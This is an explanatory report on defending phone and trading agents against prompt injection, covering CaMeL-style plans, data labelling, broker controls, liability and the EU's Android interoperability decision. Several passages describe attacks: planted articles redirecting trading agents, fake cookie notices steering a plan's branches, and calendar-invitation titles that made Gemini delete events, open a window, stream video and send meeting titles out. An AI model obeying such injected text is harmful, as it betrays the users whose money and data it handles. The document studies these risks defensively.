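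Both rules are coarser than CaMeL because they depend on whether the agent reads untrusted text at all, while CaMeL tracks which values the text has affected. CaMeL could carry out Helen's original request without asking her. The Rule of Two would require her approval, unless CaMeL's policy check counts as the kind of reliable check that Meta accepts as an alternative. Meta admits that its rule does not address agents' own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

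### Tracking data in the phone's operating system

The operating system can follow data through different companies' apps more easily than any one app can. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android that tracks private data on an agent's behalf. Before the agent sees a screen, file or notification, AOHP replaces private details with placeholders that reveal only their type, such as a payment card or a home address. The real values stay in a vault. When the agent needs to enter a card number, it gives the placeholder to a trusted part of the system, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the number itself. Labels follow the data through later copies and changes, and the system checks them before it displays, stores or sends anything.

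A hijacked agent can't reveal a card number it never received, but it can still request the wrong purchase with that card. The user's protection then depends on the policy and on how carefully she reads the approval request.

Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on 30 tasks in real apps. The average completion rate was 75.56%, compared with 54.44% on ordinary Android. On the 11 tasks that the agent finished on both systems, it used 51.55% fewer tokens and 44.21% less time on AOHP. The researchers credit these gains mainly to better interfaces, such as structured descriptions of screens and easier file handling, so the figures don't show how much the security features reduce performance.

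The security test was much smaller. The researchers built a payment app, marked its sensitive fields for AOHP and ran five checks, including whether the agent saw placeholders instead of card details and whether payments required consent. AOHP passed all five. None of the checks tested whether injected text could redirect the agent. The test also did not cover the rules AOHP uses to detect sensitive fields in apps whose developers have not marked them.

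Labels also require the system to know where data came from, and an agent on Android may not get that information. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) examined WebView, a component that apps use to display web pages. The accessibility data they inspected names the app but not the website that supplied each piece of text. If a news app displays a page containing a third party's advertisement, an agent that relies on this data sees the advertisement's text as coming from the news app. Ahn and Lee modified a browser to supply the missing information, and in 24 trials their agent never selected content from a forbidden source. The rest of the system still can't verify that the prototype's records are genuine.

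Ahn and Lee separately built a monitor that records which apps the agent has read and blocks the agent from sending anything if any of those apps is untrusted. The monitor stopped every attack they selected for testing. It also blocked harmless messages and carried its records over into a later task that involved no untrusted content. If a monitor like this treated the email app as untrusted, it would stop the agent from adding Lisa's recipe to the shopping list.

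When a model combines several inputs, no current method can reliably identify which of them shaped the output, so the software has to give the output all of their labels. Eventually everything carries every label and the labels are useless, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. Designers can let selected untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose, but someone, often the user, has to decide when that is safe.

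### Agents that work from the screen

Agents that tap through apps are likely to lose the most usefulness. They normally choose each tap based on the latest screen, and a planner with no access to the screen can't predict whether the next tap will bring up a login page, a cookie notice or an error.

Foerster and colleagues tried to make a fixed plan work anyway. Their planner writes one long program with branches for the situations it predicts. As the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a further yes-or-no check is applied to the description, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. Plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. About half of a typical desktop plan went unused in any one run.

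The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without the defence, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With the defence, it completed 62 of those 109 in at least one of five attempts, hence the claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance. On a single attempt, it completed 31, or 28%. The single-attempt figure matters more for a phone agent, because its user can't let it make a payment five times and keep the best result.

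These figures may understate what is possible now, because Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planner, and all the planners they tested date from 2025. Their protected agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. They also adapted Fides, which plans one step at a time while hiding what the tools return. It completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

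The fixed plan stopped injected text from adding actions, but attackers could still influence which of its branches the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, the quarantined model mistook the advertisement for one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the result, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

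A policy can't easily fill this gap, because the same tap at the same point on the screen could close a notice or confirm a payment. An order sent through a broker's tool specifies the share, the amount and whether to buy or sell, all of which a policy can check. A function that an Android app exposes can be equally specific. CaMeL's design is therefore much better suited to Helen's trading agent than to a phone agent that works from screenshots. To protect the phone agent in the same way, developers would first need software that reliably translates each tap into the action it will cause, which Foerster and colleagues leave to future work.

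## The case for user approval and capped accounts

A cap on an agent's money limits the user's losses even when nobody can predict what the agent will do. If Helen's agent can use only the $5,000 she gave it, the broker's software doesn't have to determine whether an order came from her, a planted article or the agent's own error. Companies that sell trading agents base much of their case on this limit. The user chooses to delegate, decides how much to risk, and can watch the agent's trades and disconnect it.

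The cap reduces how much money Helen could lose in a hijack, though it doesn't make a hijack less likely. If she has $100,000 in total, losing the whole dedicated account would cost her 5% of her money. She may reasonably accept that risk, as she might accept the risk of picking a bad stock herself.

Robinhood also has a practical argument. Its launch statement of 27 May promised customers direct access for their agents without "workarounds or unofficial APIs" (Robinhood, 2026; an API is an interface through which one program uses another). Someone determined to have an agent trade for her could otherwise give it her password, exposing every account she has with the broker. An official connection to one account is clearly safer. But the argument applies only to people who would have used a workaround, and Robinhood does not estimate their number.

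Customers have signed up quickly. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by 29 July and that these accounts held over $100 million. The average balance was about $1,000, which is consistent with people setting aside small sums, although a few large accounts could hold much of the money. The company reported over 150,000 customers with these accounts in its 29 September announcement of new trading products. Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000, under 1% of Robinhood's customers, and more than $1.6 billion in trades. The trading total counts the same money each time an agent buys or sells with it, so it does not measure customers' gains or losses.

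### What Robinhood allows an agent to do

To use an outside agent, a Robinhood customer needs an ordinary individual account in good standing. She connects the agent, opens a second, non-retirement account for it and deposits money. At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood has since added options and crypto. According to Finder, agents still can't place options orders that combine several contracts, and they can't transfer crypto, lend it or stake it (lock it up to earn a reward). The ban on transfers matters most for security because it has the same effect as an exchange key that doesn't permit withdrawals.

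The dedicated account limits what the agent can trade but not what it can see. According to Robinhood's help page, an agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, as well as her account numbers and watchlists. Some of this is useful. If Helen's retirement savings are mostly in technology funds, her agent should consider that before it buys more technology shares, but it doesn't need her account numbers to do so.

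Robinhood chose a narrower design for the credit card it launched on the same day. The agent gets a separate virtual card with a spending limit, and by default it can't access the customer's main card number or any other account information. Robinhood can evidently build a product that gives the agent little information beyond its spending limit. It could offer the same option for trading, though the agent's advice would be somewhat worse.

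The rules on approval have changed since May. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". It warns on its help pages that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told the agent not to ask. Robinhood's list of tools separates simulating an order from placing it, so a hijacked agent might skip the preview.

In September, Robinhood introduced agents that run inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood says on its product page that trade approvals are on by default for these agents, so the customer reviews each trade before the agent places it. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents and that some customers don't have them yet. Two people with identical accounts may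 therefore have different protection if one uses Robinhood's agent and the other connects her own.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release let them switch approvals off, which allowed the agent to submit trades without further review. Testers could also create automations, which are tasks that run on a schedule, as often as every minute, or when the market moves in a certain way. With approvals off, an automation could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. The public terms may differ.

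Robinhood plans a similar feature for the public, called Agent Loops, in which an agent researches and trades continuously or on a schedule. This will be hard to combine with user approval. If the agent decides to sell while the user is asleep, the order must either wait until the user wakes up or go through without their approval.

The app also notifies customers after every trade, shows a live record of the agent's activity, and lets them disconnect an outside agent with one tap. Under the employee agreement, however, disabling the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel or reverse orders that Robinhood had already received. Helen can use a notification to prevent the next bad trade, but it often arrives too late to stop the one it reports.

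### How other brokers limit their agents

Finder compared five companies' disclosures in a review that Boston 25 News carried. The table combines that review with the Robinhood pages above. A blank means the review does not mention such a control, though the company may still have one.

| Product | Money within the agent's reach | Limits the user can set | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separately funded account | Amount deposited | On by default for in-app agents, still being introduced for outside ones |
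| Coinbase for Agents | Isolated sub-account | Total capital, permitted assets, size of each trade | |
| Coinbase Advisor | | | Required before any action |
| Public Agents | Brokerage account | | User approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi Composer | | Trading rules, set in advance | User decides on the strategy |
| Webull MCP Server | Primary brokerage account | | |

Webull has the weakest funding safeguards. Its agents connect directly to the customer's main account, and Finder found no separate account for them in the company's disclosures. If Helen kept $60,000 there, she could not rely on a $5,000 cap. Webull also lets agents trade futures, which Robinhood does not yet allow. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, and a trader can lose more than she put down.

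Coinbase offers the most detailed limits of the five. A list of permitted assets would protect against the planted article better than a cap, because an agent that may buy only a few widely traded coins can't buy the obscure one an attacker wants to sell. A limit on the size of each trade is less useful alone. If Helen allowed $500 per trade, an agent could still spend $5,000 in seconds by placing ten orders, so she would also need a daily trading limit.

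Public and SoFi ask for the user's judgment earlier. On Public, the user approves an agent once, before it goes live, and is responsible for checking its instructions. With SoFi's Composer, the user sets trading rules and can test them on past prices before switching them on. Finder describes Composer as a more cautious choice than an autonomous agent. Injected text can't influence a rule that depends only on prices, much as it can't change a fixed plan in CaMeL. But such a rule also can't react to the news, which Helen wants her agent to do.

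Robinhood's is the only product for which the review mentions a way to disconnect the agent at any time. For the other products, customers should find out before they start how to revoke access and what happens to orders already placed. Telling an agent to stop is different from disconnecting it from the broker, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, or is following someone else's, may ignore the command.

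### Controls for Gemini and Siri

According to Google's account of Android's safeguards, Gemini starts to operate an app only when the user asks, can use only the apps the user has allowed, and is "designed to require" confirmation before a purchase. While it works, a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google has also promised a setting, due later in 2026, to turn automation on for specific apps, and a record of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the previous 24 hours.

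The rule on purchases covers the action most likely to cost money, but an agent could also do harm without buying anything, such as by sending a private photo to the wrong person or cancelling a hotel booking. The list of allowed apps doesn't help much, since the user has to allow the messaging app before Gemini can send any message. A record of the past day would help the user find out what happened, although it lists only apps, not individual taps.

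Apple leaves more of the decision to each app's developer. Siri can act in other companies' apps through App Intents, a framework in which developers declare the actions their apps offer, much like AppFunctions on Android. A developer can require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs, and can have the system ask her to confirm it. A banking app's developer knows that a transfer is riskier than a balance check and can set stricter requirements for it. But the user depends on each developer's judgment, and two apps that send money may not ask for the same confirmation.

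Phones have no general equivalent of the dedicated account. A phone agent works with the user's real contacts, messages and saved cards. The user can cap purchases by saving only a prepaid card, or a virtual card with a limit, in the apps the agent uses. She can't set a similar limit on how much a message might damage a friendship or how much of a secret it might reveal.

### What Helen could lose from a $5,000 account

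Suppose Helen's dedicated account holds $5,000 of shares, all paid for in full. The most she can lose directly is $5,000, and only if everything in the account becomes worthless. A planted article would probably cost her less. If it made the agent sell all her shares and buy an obscure stock at twice its later price, she would lose $2,500.

Many small losses can also add up without any single order looking alarming. If each round of selling everything and buying new shares loses 1% of the account to unfavourable prices, she has $5,000 × 0.99^*n* left after *n* rounds. One round every trading day for ten weeks would leave about $3,025.

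Buying options does not change the cap, but it makes a total loss much more likely. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $50, and the right to buy it for $50 within a month costs $2. US options usually cover 100 shares each, so $5,000 buys 25 options. If the share is still at $50 when they expire, the options are worth nothing and Helen has lost the whole $5,000, whereas she would have lost nothing if she had bought the shares.

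Borrowing can push losses above the cap. US rules generally let investors borrow up to half the price of the shares they buy, so Helen's $5,000 could pay for $10,000 of stock. If the stock fell by 80% overnight, perhaps after a failed drug trial, she would own $2,000 of shares and still owe the broker $5,000. She would have lost her original $5,000 and another $3,000. A broker will usually sell a borrower's shares before the losses get so large, but it can't sell in time if the price drops in a single jump. The employee agreement allowed testers to open the agent's account with borrowing and warned that they could lose more than they had put in.

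Even without borrowing, the agent's trades can create costs outside the account. Helen may owe tax if the agent sells shares at a profit. US tax law also restricts deductions for shares sold at a loss if the investor buys them again within 30 days, even in a different account. The agent's purchase in the dedicated account could therefore cost Helen a deduction on a sale she made elsewhere. The employee agreement also made testers responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, even if they had not intended it.

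The cap doesn't limit what the agent can reveal. If Helen has $95,000 in her other accounts, a hijacked agent can read those balances, and it may be able to pass them on if it can also open web pages or send email. A fraudster who knew her account number and last three trades could convincingly pose as her broker on the phone. Disconnecting the agent would not bring the information back. Robinhood also warns that once data reaches the company that runs an outside agent's model, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

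Helen can reduce this risk by opening the dedicated account with a broker where she has no other money. She would give up the agent's advice about her savings as a whole, but she would limit the information it can read as well as the money it can use.

### Who bears the loss

All five companies make the customer responsible for investment losses. Robinhood's customers accept "all risk" for orders their agents place. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions, and Public makes customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them. Coinbase Advisor is registered as an investment adviser and has a duty to act in its clients' interest, but its terms make clients fully responsible for their own trading.

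US investor protection offers little help. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. If an agent exchanges Helen's shares for a worthless stock, the broker is still solvent and nothing is missing from her account, so SIPC would not cover her loss. SIPC also does not cover losses from falling prices or bad advice, or protect crypto held through Robinhood.

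The rules on unauthorised payments are more generous, but they were written for stolen cards and passwords. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its regulations, a bank must limit a customer's losses when someone takes money from her account without authority. But the official commentary says that if she gave someone her card or code and that person spends more than she permitted, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. The rules also exclude transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities, so they would not cover Helen's shares.

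It is unclear how this applies to software. A bank could compare the agent to a relative who borrowed the card and overspent, or it could treat the agent's payment as the customer's own. A customer has a better argument if her agent was hijacked than if it simply bought the wrong thing, because a stranger she never authorised caused the payment.

US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If an agent set up by the cardholder gives a merchant a valid card number, the merchant can argue that the agent had authority. In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the payer's bank must normally refund unauthorised payments. Whether a general instruction to an agent counts as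 consent to each later payment is open to dispute. Approving each payment helps customers stop bad ones, but it would also make their consent much easier to prove, which could weaken their claim to a refund if they approve a bad payment by mistake.

### What regulators have said

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned about agents acting without human approval and about badly designed reward functions, the measures of success that software is designed to maximise. An agent rewarded for short-term profit, for example, might take risks that later ruin the investor. FINRA expects brokerage firms to have a framework for supervising such tools. Its rules apply to AI as to any other technology, but they don't specifically address an agent that a customer brings from another company.

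Robinhood states in its terms that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. If a broker's duty to supervise covers orders from those agents, a disclaimer to the customer may not satisfy the regulator. If it does not, nobody in the brokerage industry has to check how the agents reach their decisions.

In June 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's obligations still apply when a third party's AI places the trade. They requested an answer by 31 July. Nobody had reported a public reply from the SEC when the review in Boston 25 News appeared.

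In May 2024, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, stated that firms using AI to serve retail investors must still act in their clients' best interests, and that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement is stricter in tone than the American platforms' terms, but it concerns tools that the firm itself uses. It does not address what a broker owes a client who connects her own agent.

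### The companies' reply

Brokers can answer that customers who choose their own investments have always borne the losses. If Helen read a misleading article and bought a bad stock herself, her broker would not repay her. And if brokers promised to refund agents' bad trades, a customer could let an agent gamble, keep the profits and blame the agent for the losses. This is a good reason to leave ordinary investment risk with the customer.

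That reason is weaker when the agent does something the customer never asked for. Robinhood partly accepts this distinction, since it promises to compare the customer's request with the agent's actions in a dispute. In its launch statement, Robinhood does not promise to repay her if the two don't match, or explain how staff would see a request she typed into another company's software. This should be easier for the in-app agent, because under the employee agreement Robinhood logged the testers' prompts and everything the agent did in response.

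Robinhood also has more responsibility in practice for its own agent than for outside agents, whatever its terms say. The employee agreement describes the agent's output as the work of another company's model, but Robinhood chooses which models to offer, builds the tools and decides whether approvals start on or off. Customers can't inspect or change most of this. Robinhood turns approvals on by default for its own agent, which suggests it recognises how much its choices matter. It would be reasonable to give customers who connect outside agents the same protection.

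More broadly, the companies reply that customers can supervise their agents, with notifications and a button to stop them. Robinhood's risk disclosure makes customers responsible for "monitoring positions" and ensuring that the agent works as intended, but it also warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. If a customer trades only with cash she can afford to lose, the cap still limits her losses when she isn't watching. If she borrows, or if her agent can read and send out details of her other accounts, her protection depends much more on noticing problems in time.

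## The case for restricting which agents may operate apps, and the case against

Phone makers, app owners and banks want to decide which agents may operate apps, so that only agents somebody has checked get deep access to a phone or an account. They would rather not rely on the user to notice a bad agent. Competition authorities and independent developers would let the user choose, objecting that many of these gatekeepers sell AI assistants themselves. If Google decides which agents may work on Android, for example, it also decides which companies may compete with Gemini.

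### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and tapped through other companies' apps to compare prices or order food. It used a system-level Android permission to simulate touches in any app. Android grants this permission only to software signed by the phone's maker, and users cannot grant it to apps they download, so ByteDance needed ZTE's cooperation.

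Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out when the assistant operated it. Alipay and several banking apps also showed security warnings or did not work. Tencent's side told Chinese media that it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered WeChat's existing security controls. ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with users' authorisation and left payments to them. It still stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and on 5 December it announced limits on the assistant's use of banking and payment apps, apps that reward users for activity, and some games.

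Banks have a good reason to be wary of agents. Thieves use software to empty accounts, so banks' fraud controls check for signs that software is operating an account, and a helpful agent produces the same signs. But Tencent and Alibaba, whose affiliate runs Alipay, have their own AI assistants, so they may also have a competitive reason to block others. Outsiders can't tell from a blocked login whether the company is protecting its customers or hindering a rival. ZTE built the assistant into its phone, but its approval wasn't enough to stop the apps from blocking it.

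### Amazon and Perplexity

In a similar dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary browser, that Perplexity carried on after Amazon told it to stop, and that the agent put customers' data at risk. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers in front of its advertising.

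On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put her order on hold without deciding who was right.

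Amazon relies on the main US anti-hacking law, which covers unauthorised access whether or not that access is safe. If Amazon's view prevails, a shop could shut out an agent with a perfect security record. Helen's broker could make the same argument against any agent that logs in with her password, even at her request. Under Perplexity's view, the customer's permission would be enough, even if the agent was carelessly built.

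### What the European Commission ordered

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to open phone operating systems to others. Its Digital Markets Act sets rules for very large platforms, and Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that Google's own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, adopted a binding decision on how this requirement applies to AI assistants. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. Google may require assistants to be certified before they can use five of them.

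| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps have exposed, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search stored data that the apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
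| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and sensors to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Home button, wake word, on-device models (two features) and background running | Start easily and run as well as Gemini does | No |

Google's conditions may concern privacy, security and system integrity. They must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google may not add commercial ones. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to assess each assistant. Google must release the features with Android 18, by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

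The user must consent before an assistant gets access to any feature. The app must also have opted in before an assistant can use exposed functions or stored data. For screen automation, the kind of access Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. The decision binds Google, so a bank that detects an agent in its app could presumably still block it, as the Chinese apps did.

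### The argument for opening the phone

Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, argues that because most people carry only one phone, whoever controls its operating system controls which AI services can compete. An assistant that starts with exclusive access attracts more users, improves by learning from them and becomes harder to catch, which is how Bruegel thinks Google came to dominate search. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes Gemini as having full access to Android's key functions and rival assistants as having restricted access.

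App owners can also act as gatekeepers. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta abused a dominant position, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). The case concerns assistants that people chat with inside WhatsApp, not agents that operate the app, but in both situations the company that controls access has a competing product.

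Supporters of open access object to the decision's certification provision, which was not in the April draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most, because they let an assistant see what is happening and act on it. The analysis also finds the decision hard to reconcile with an earlier one against Apple, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits and dismissed trust as too subjective a test. Now an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google will write the detailed criteria. Because the standard is vague, Google could delay a competitor and cite security as the reason.

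### Google's and Apple's objections

Google objected on the day of the decision. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them, and that the ruling removes this safeguard. Two of the company's security executives gave a fuller account in August. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, make three main complaints:

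- Any app could ask for live input from the microphone, camera and screen, because ambient data is not among the restricted features.
- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation, which a fraudster could talk them into doing.
- Independent certifiers could admit an agent to the restricted features without oversight from Google or the phone's maker.

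The complaint about ambient data is correct about the missing certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman go too far in calling the access "hidden", since the Commission applies the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google's own services. But a user who agrees once may forget that an app is still listening, and a recording of a private conversation can do harm even if the app never taps anything on the screen.

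The bypass could matter more, because a fraudster who can persuade someone to read out a bank code can probably persuade them to dismiss a warning. The Commission's public explanation stresses user choice and does not mention a bypass, so the bypass's effect will depend on how Google builds it. Requiring several steps and a waiting period would protect a victim who is being rushed much better than a single button would, though the Commission forbids unnecessary friction.

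Google's complaint about certifiers conflicts with Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, under which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Part of Google's concern remains, because a certifier might admit an agent that Google would have rejected, and Google would then have to act after the agent was already on people's phones.

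Kleidermacher and Liderman also cite large figures for fraud, including $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in a year. These figures show that phones are a major target, but they count scams of every kind and don't measure how much fraud rival assistants would add. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed the article work for laboratories that test or certify products, so they know the subject well and would also gain from stricter certification.

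Apple (2026) had raised similar objections to the April draft. It argues that no user can judge the combined effect of letting an app watch the screen, read other apps' data and act in them, and that a consent screen explaining all this would be too long for anyone to read. Apple proposes instead that the user's chosen assistant send its requests to a trusted agent belonging to the operating system, which would check them and carry them out in the user's apps.

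This would keep raw data and direct control away from the assistant, and the phone could apply one set of rules to every company's agent. But the gatekeeper would supply the trusted agent, so it would learn what its rivals' users were asking for and could serve them slowly or badly. An attacker might also hijack the trusted agent if it read untrusted text. Apple has a stake in the question, since the same article of the DMA applies to the iPhone. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the security argument as a lobbying strategy. That may explain why the companies make the argument so forcefully, but it does not settle whether the argument is wrong.

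Not all independent developers side with the Commission, either. ACT, a trade group for app developers, argued that the draft put unrestricted access ahead of privacy, security and intellectual property. It feared, for example, that if a health app stored data on the phone so that its user could search it, other companies' AI apps could read that data too. The final decision addresses much of this concern by covering only data that both the app's developer and the user have chosen to share.

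In April 2026, *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, suggested a compromise. Every developer would get ordinary app-level access, but deep system access would require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The final decision also has two tiers, but Google writes the conditions for the upper one.

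On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. Google's director of competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, but Google has also requested interim relief, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains. If the court grants that request, rivals may have to wait for the access the Commission ordered.

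### What vetting can and cannot stop

Vetting works best against an agent whose developer means harm. A certifier can identify the developer, check where the agent sends data and refuse an agent that asks for more access than it needs. A developer with a company and a reputation to lose is less likely to steal from users, and Google can cut off a developer that does.

Restricting which agents may operate apps won't stop every hostile app. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that used Android's accessibility service to read other apps, intercept security codes and start fraudulent bank transfers. SharkBot shows how dangerous control over other apps can be, but criminals distributed it through Google's own Play store and did not need any of the access that the Commission has now ordered. A fraudster who can already get an accessibility service switched on gains less from screen automation than Google's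 warnings suggest. The new route could be safer for honest agents, because they would no longer need the accessibility service.

Certification can also catch carelessness. A tester can check whether an agent stores passwords safely, asks before it pays and stops when the user tells it to. The tester can also run a standard set of injection attacks and reject agents that fail too many. This would keep out the weakest models, which matters because the attacks' success rates differ so much between models. But the results can quickly go out of date, because a company can replace the model on its servers the day after certification. A certifier would therefore have to repeat the tests after every major change to the model or the tools.

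Vetting offers the least protection when a well-built agent reads hostile text. A certified assistant that opens a user's email reads the same words as an uncertified one, and it may have wider permissions because it passed. Apple itself notes that attackers in a public competition beat every leading model tested, and any certifier would probably approve the companies that made those models. Researchers have also hijacked Google's own assistant, Gemini, which has the deepest access of all. Prompt injection is therefore a better reason to limit what every agent can do, including Gemini, than to keep rivals out.

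Google could argue that certifying agents lets it respond faster to an attack, because it can contact the developer, suspend the affected assistant and warn users. This is a real benefit, but Google also has to be willing to suspend its own assistant, Gemini, when Gemini is at fault. A commitment to do so would be easier to believe if an independent body could order the suspension of any assistant.

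### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Neither side has yet measured how much harm open access adds. Unless the court intervenes, these features will open in the EU from August 2027. Researchers could then compare losses per user of phone agents before and after the change, both in the EU and in countries where Google keeps the features closed. If losses rose only in the EU, that would support Google's case, especially if they came through the newly opened features. If they came mainly through accessibility services or stolen passwords, the decision would not explain them well.

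Researchers would also need to separate certified agents from those that users let in through a bypass. If nearly all the harm came from agents using the bypass, the remedy would be to make the bypass stricter, and the case against certified rivals would be weak. If certified agents from other companies lost users' money much more often than Gemini did on the same kinds of task, Google would have good grounds for controlling them more closely. Laboratory tests could help sooner, by giving Gemini and its rivals the same tasks and the same kinds of injected text on identical phones and counting the hijacks.

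Researchers need data on many users to tell whether open access increases rare losses. Suppose one user in 10,000 loses money to an agent each year under restricted access, and open access doubles that rate. With 100,000 users in each group, researchers would expect about 10 cases under restricted access and 20 under open access. Even if access made no difference, chance would split 30 cases at least that unevenly about one time in ten. With a million users in each group, the expected counts would be 100 and 200, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

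Counting victims would also require someone to collect incident data from banks, phone makers and the assistants' developers, in a form that lets outsiders compare Gemini with its competitors. The decision requires Google to report on how it implements the features, but those reports track its compliance. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google must supply a publishable version of only its final report on each feature, unless the Commission requests public versions of the others.

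## How outside text reaches a phone agent

The more easily a stranger can redirect a phone agent under ordinary conditions, the more protection it needs. Attackers can send a message to anyone whose address or number they know. Attacks that require the attacker's own app on the victim's phone can reach far fewer people, but the app gives the attacker more ways to interfere. Researchers have hijacked Google's Gemini with messages alone, but they have tested attacks from installed apps mostly on open-source research agents.

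### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In a typical attack, an attacker who knew the victim's email address sent her an invitation with injected text in its title. Nothing happened until she asked Gemini about her upcoming events. Gemini then fetched the event titles and treated the injected text as an instruction.

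Google had designed Gemini to limit such damage. Separate components handle the calendar, email and home devices, and only a central model can start them. The calendar component could not open a window itself, but it passed the event titles and the injected text to the central model, which could.

The researchers ran the attacks only on their own accounts and devices. Gemini deleted a calendar event, switched on a boiler and opened a window. On Android, where Gemini can launch other apps, it also started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The paper lists 14 harmful outcomes. For one of these, the paper only argues that the email attack could become a worm that spreads from inbox to inbox. Another relies on earlier work by a different researcher.

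Nassi and colleagues rate ten of the 14 outcomes as high to critical risks, using a method adapted from the car industry. They score each attack from 0 to 3 on equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge required, preparation time and what the victim has to do. An attack that needs a laptop, a graduate's computing skills, an email address and less than a day's work, and that starts with a routine request to Gemini, scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. They call an attack "very likely" if it scores 2.4 or more. The score measures how easily someone could attempt an attack, and they don't report how often the attacks succeeded.

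The attack also depends on the victim's calendar settings, because some users see invitations only from people they know or only after accepting them. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default settings, and add that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a boss, a spouse or a former friend. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the same attack, notes that the injected text may not take effect even when the victim asks about her events.

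The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter checks on links and better classifiers for injected text. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to test these defences. Google calls the attack scenarios "theoretical", but the researchers' videos show Gemini carrying them out.

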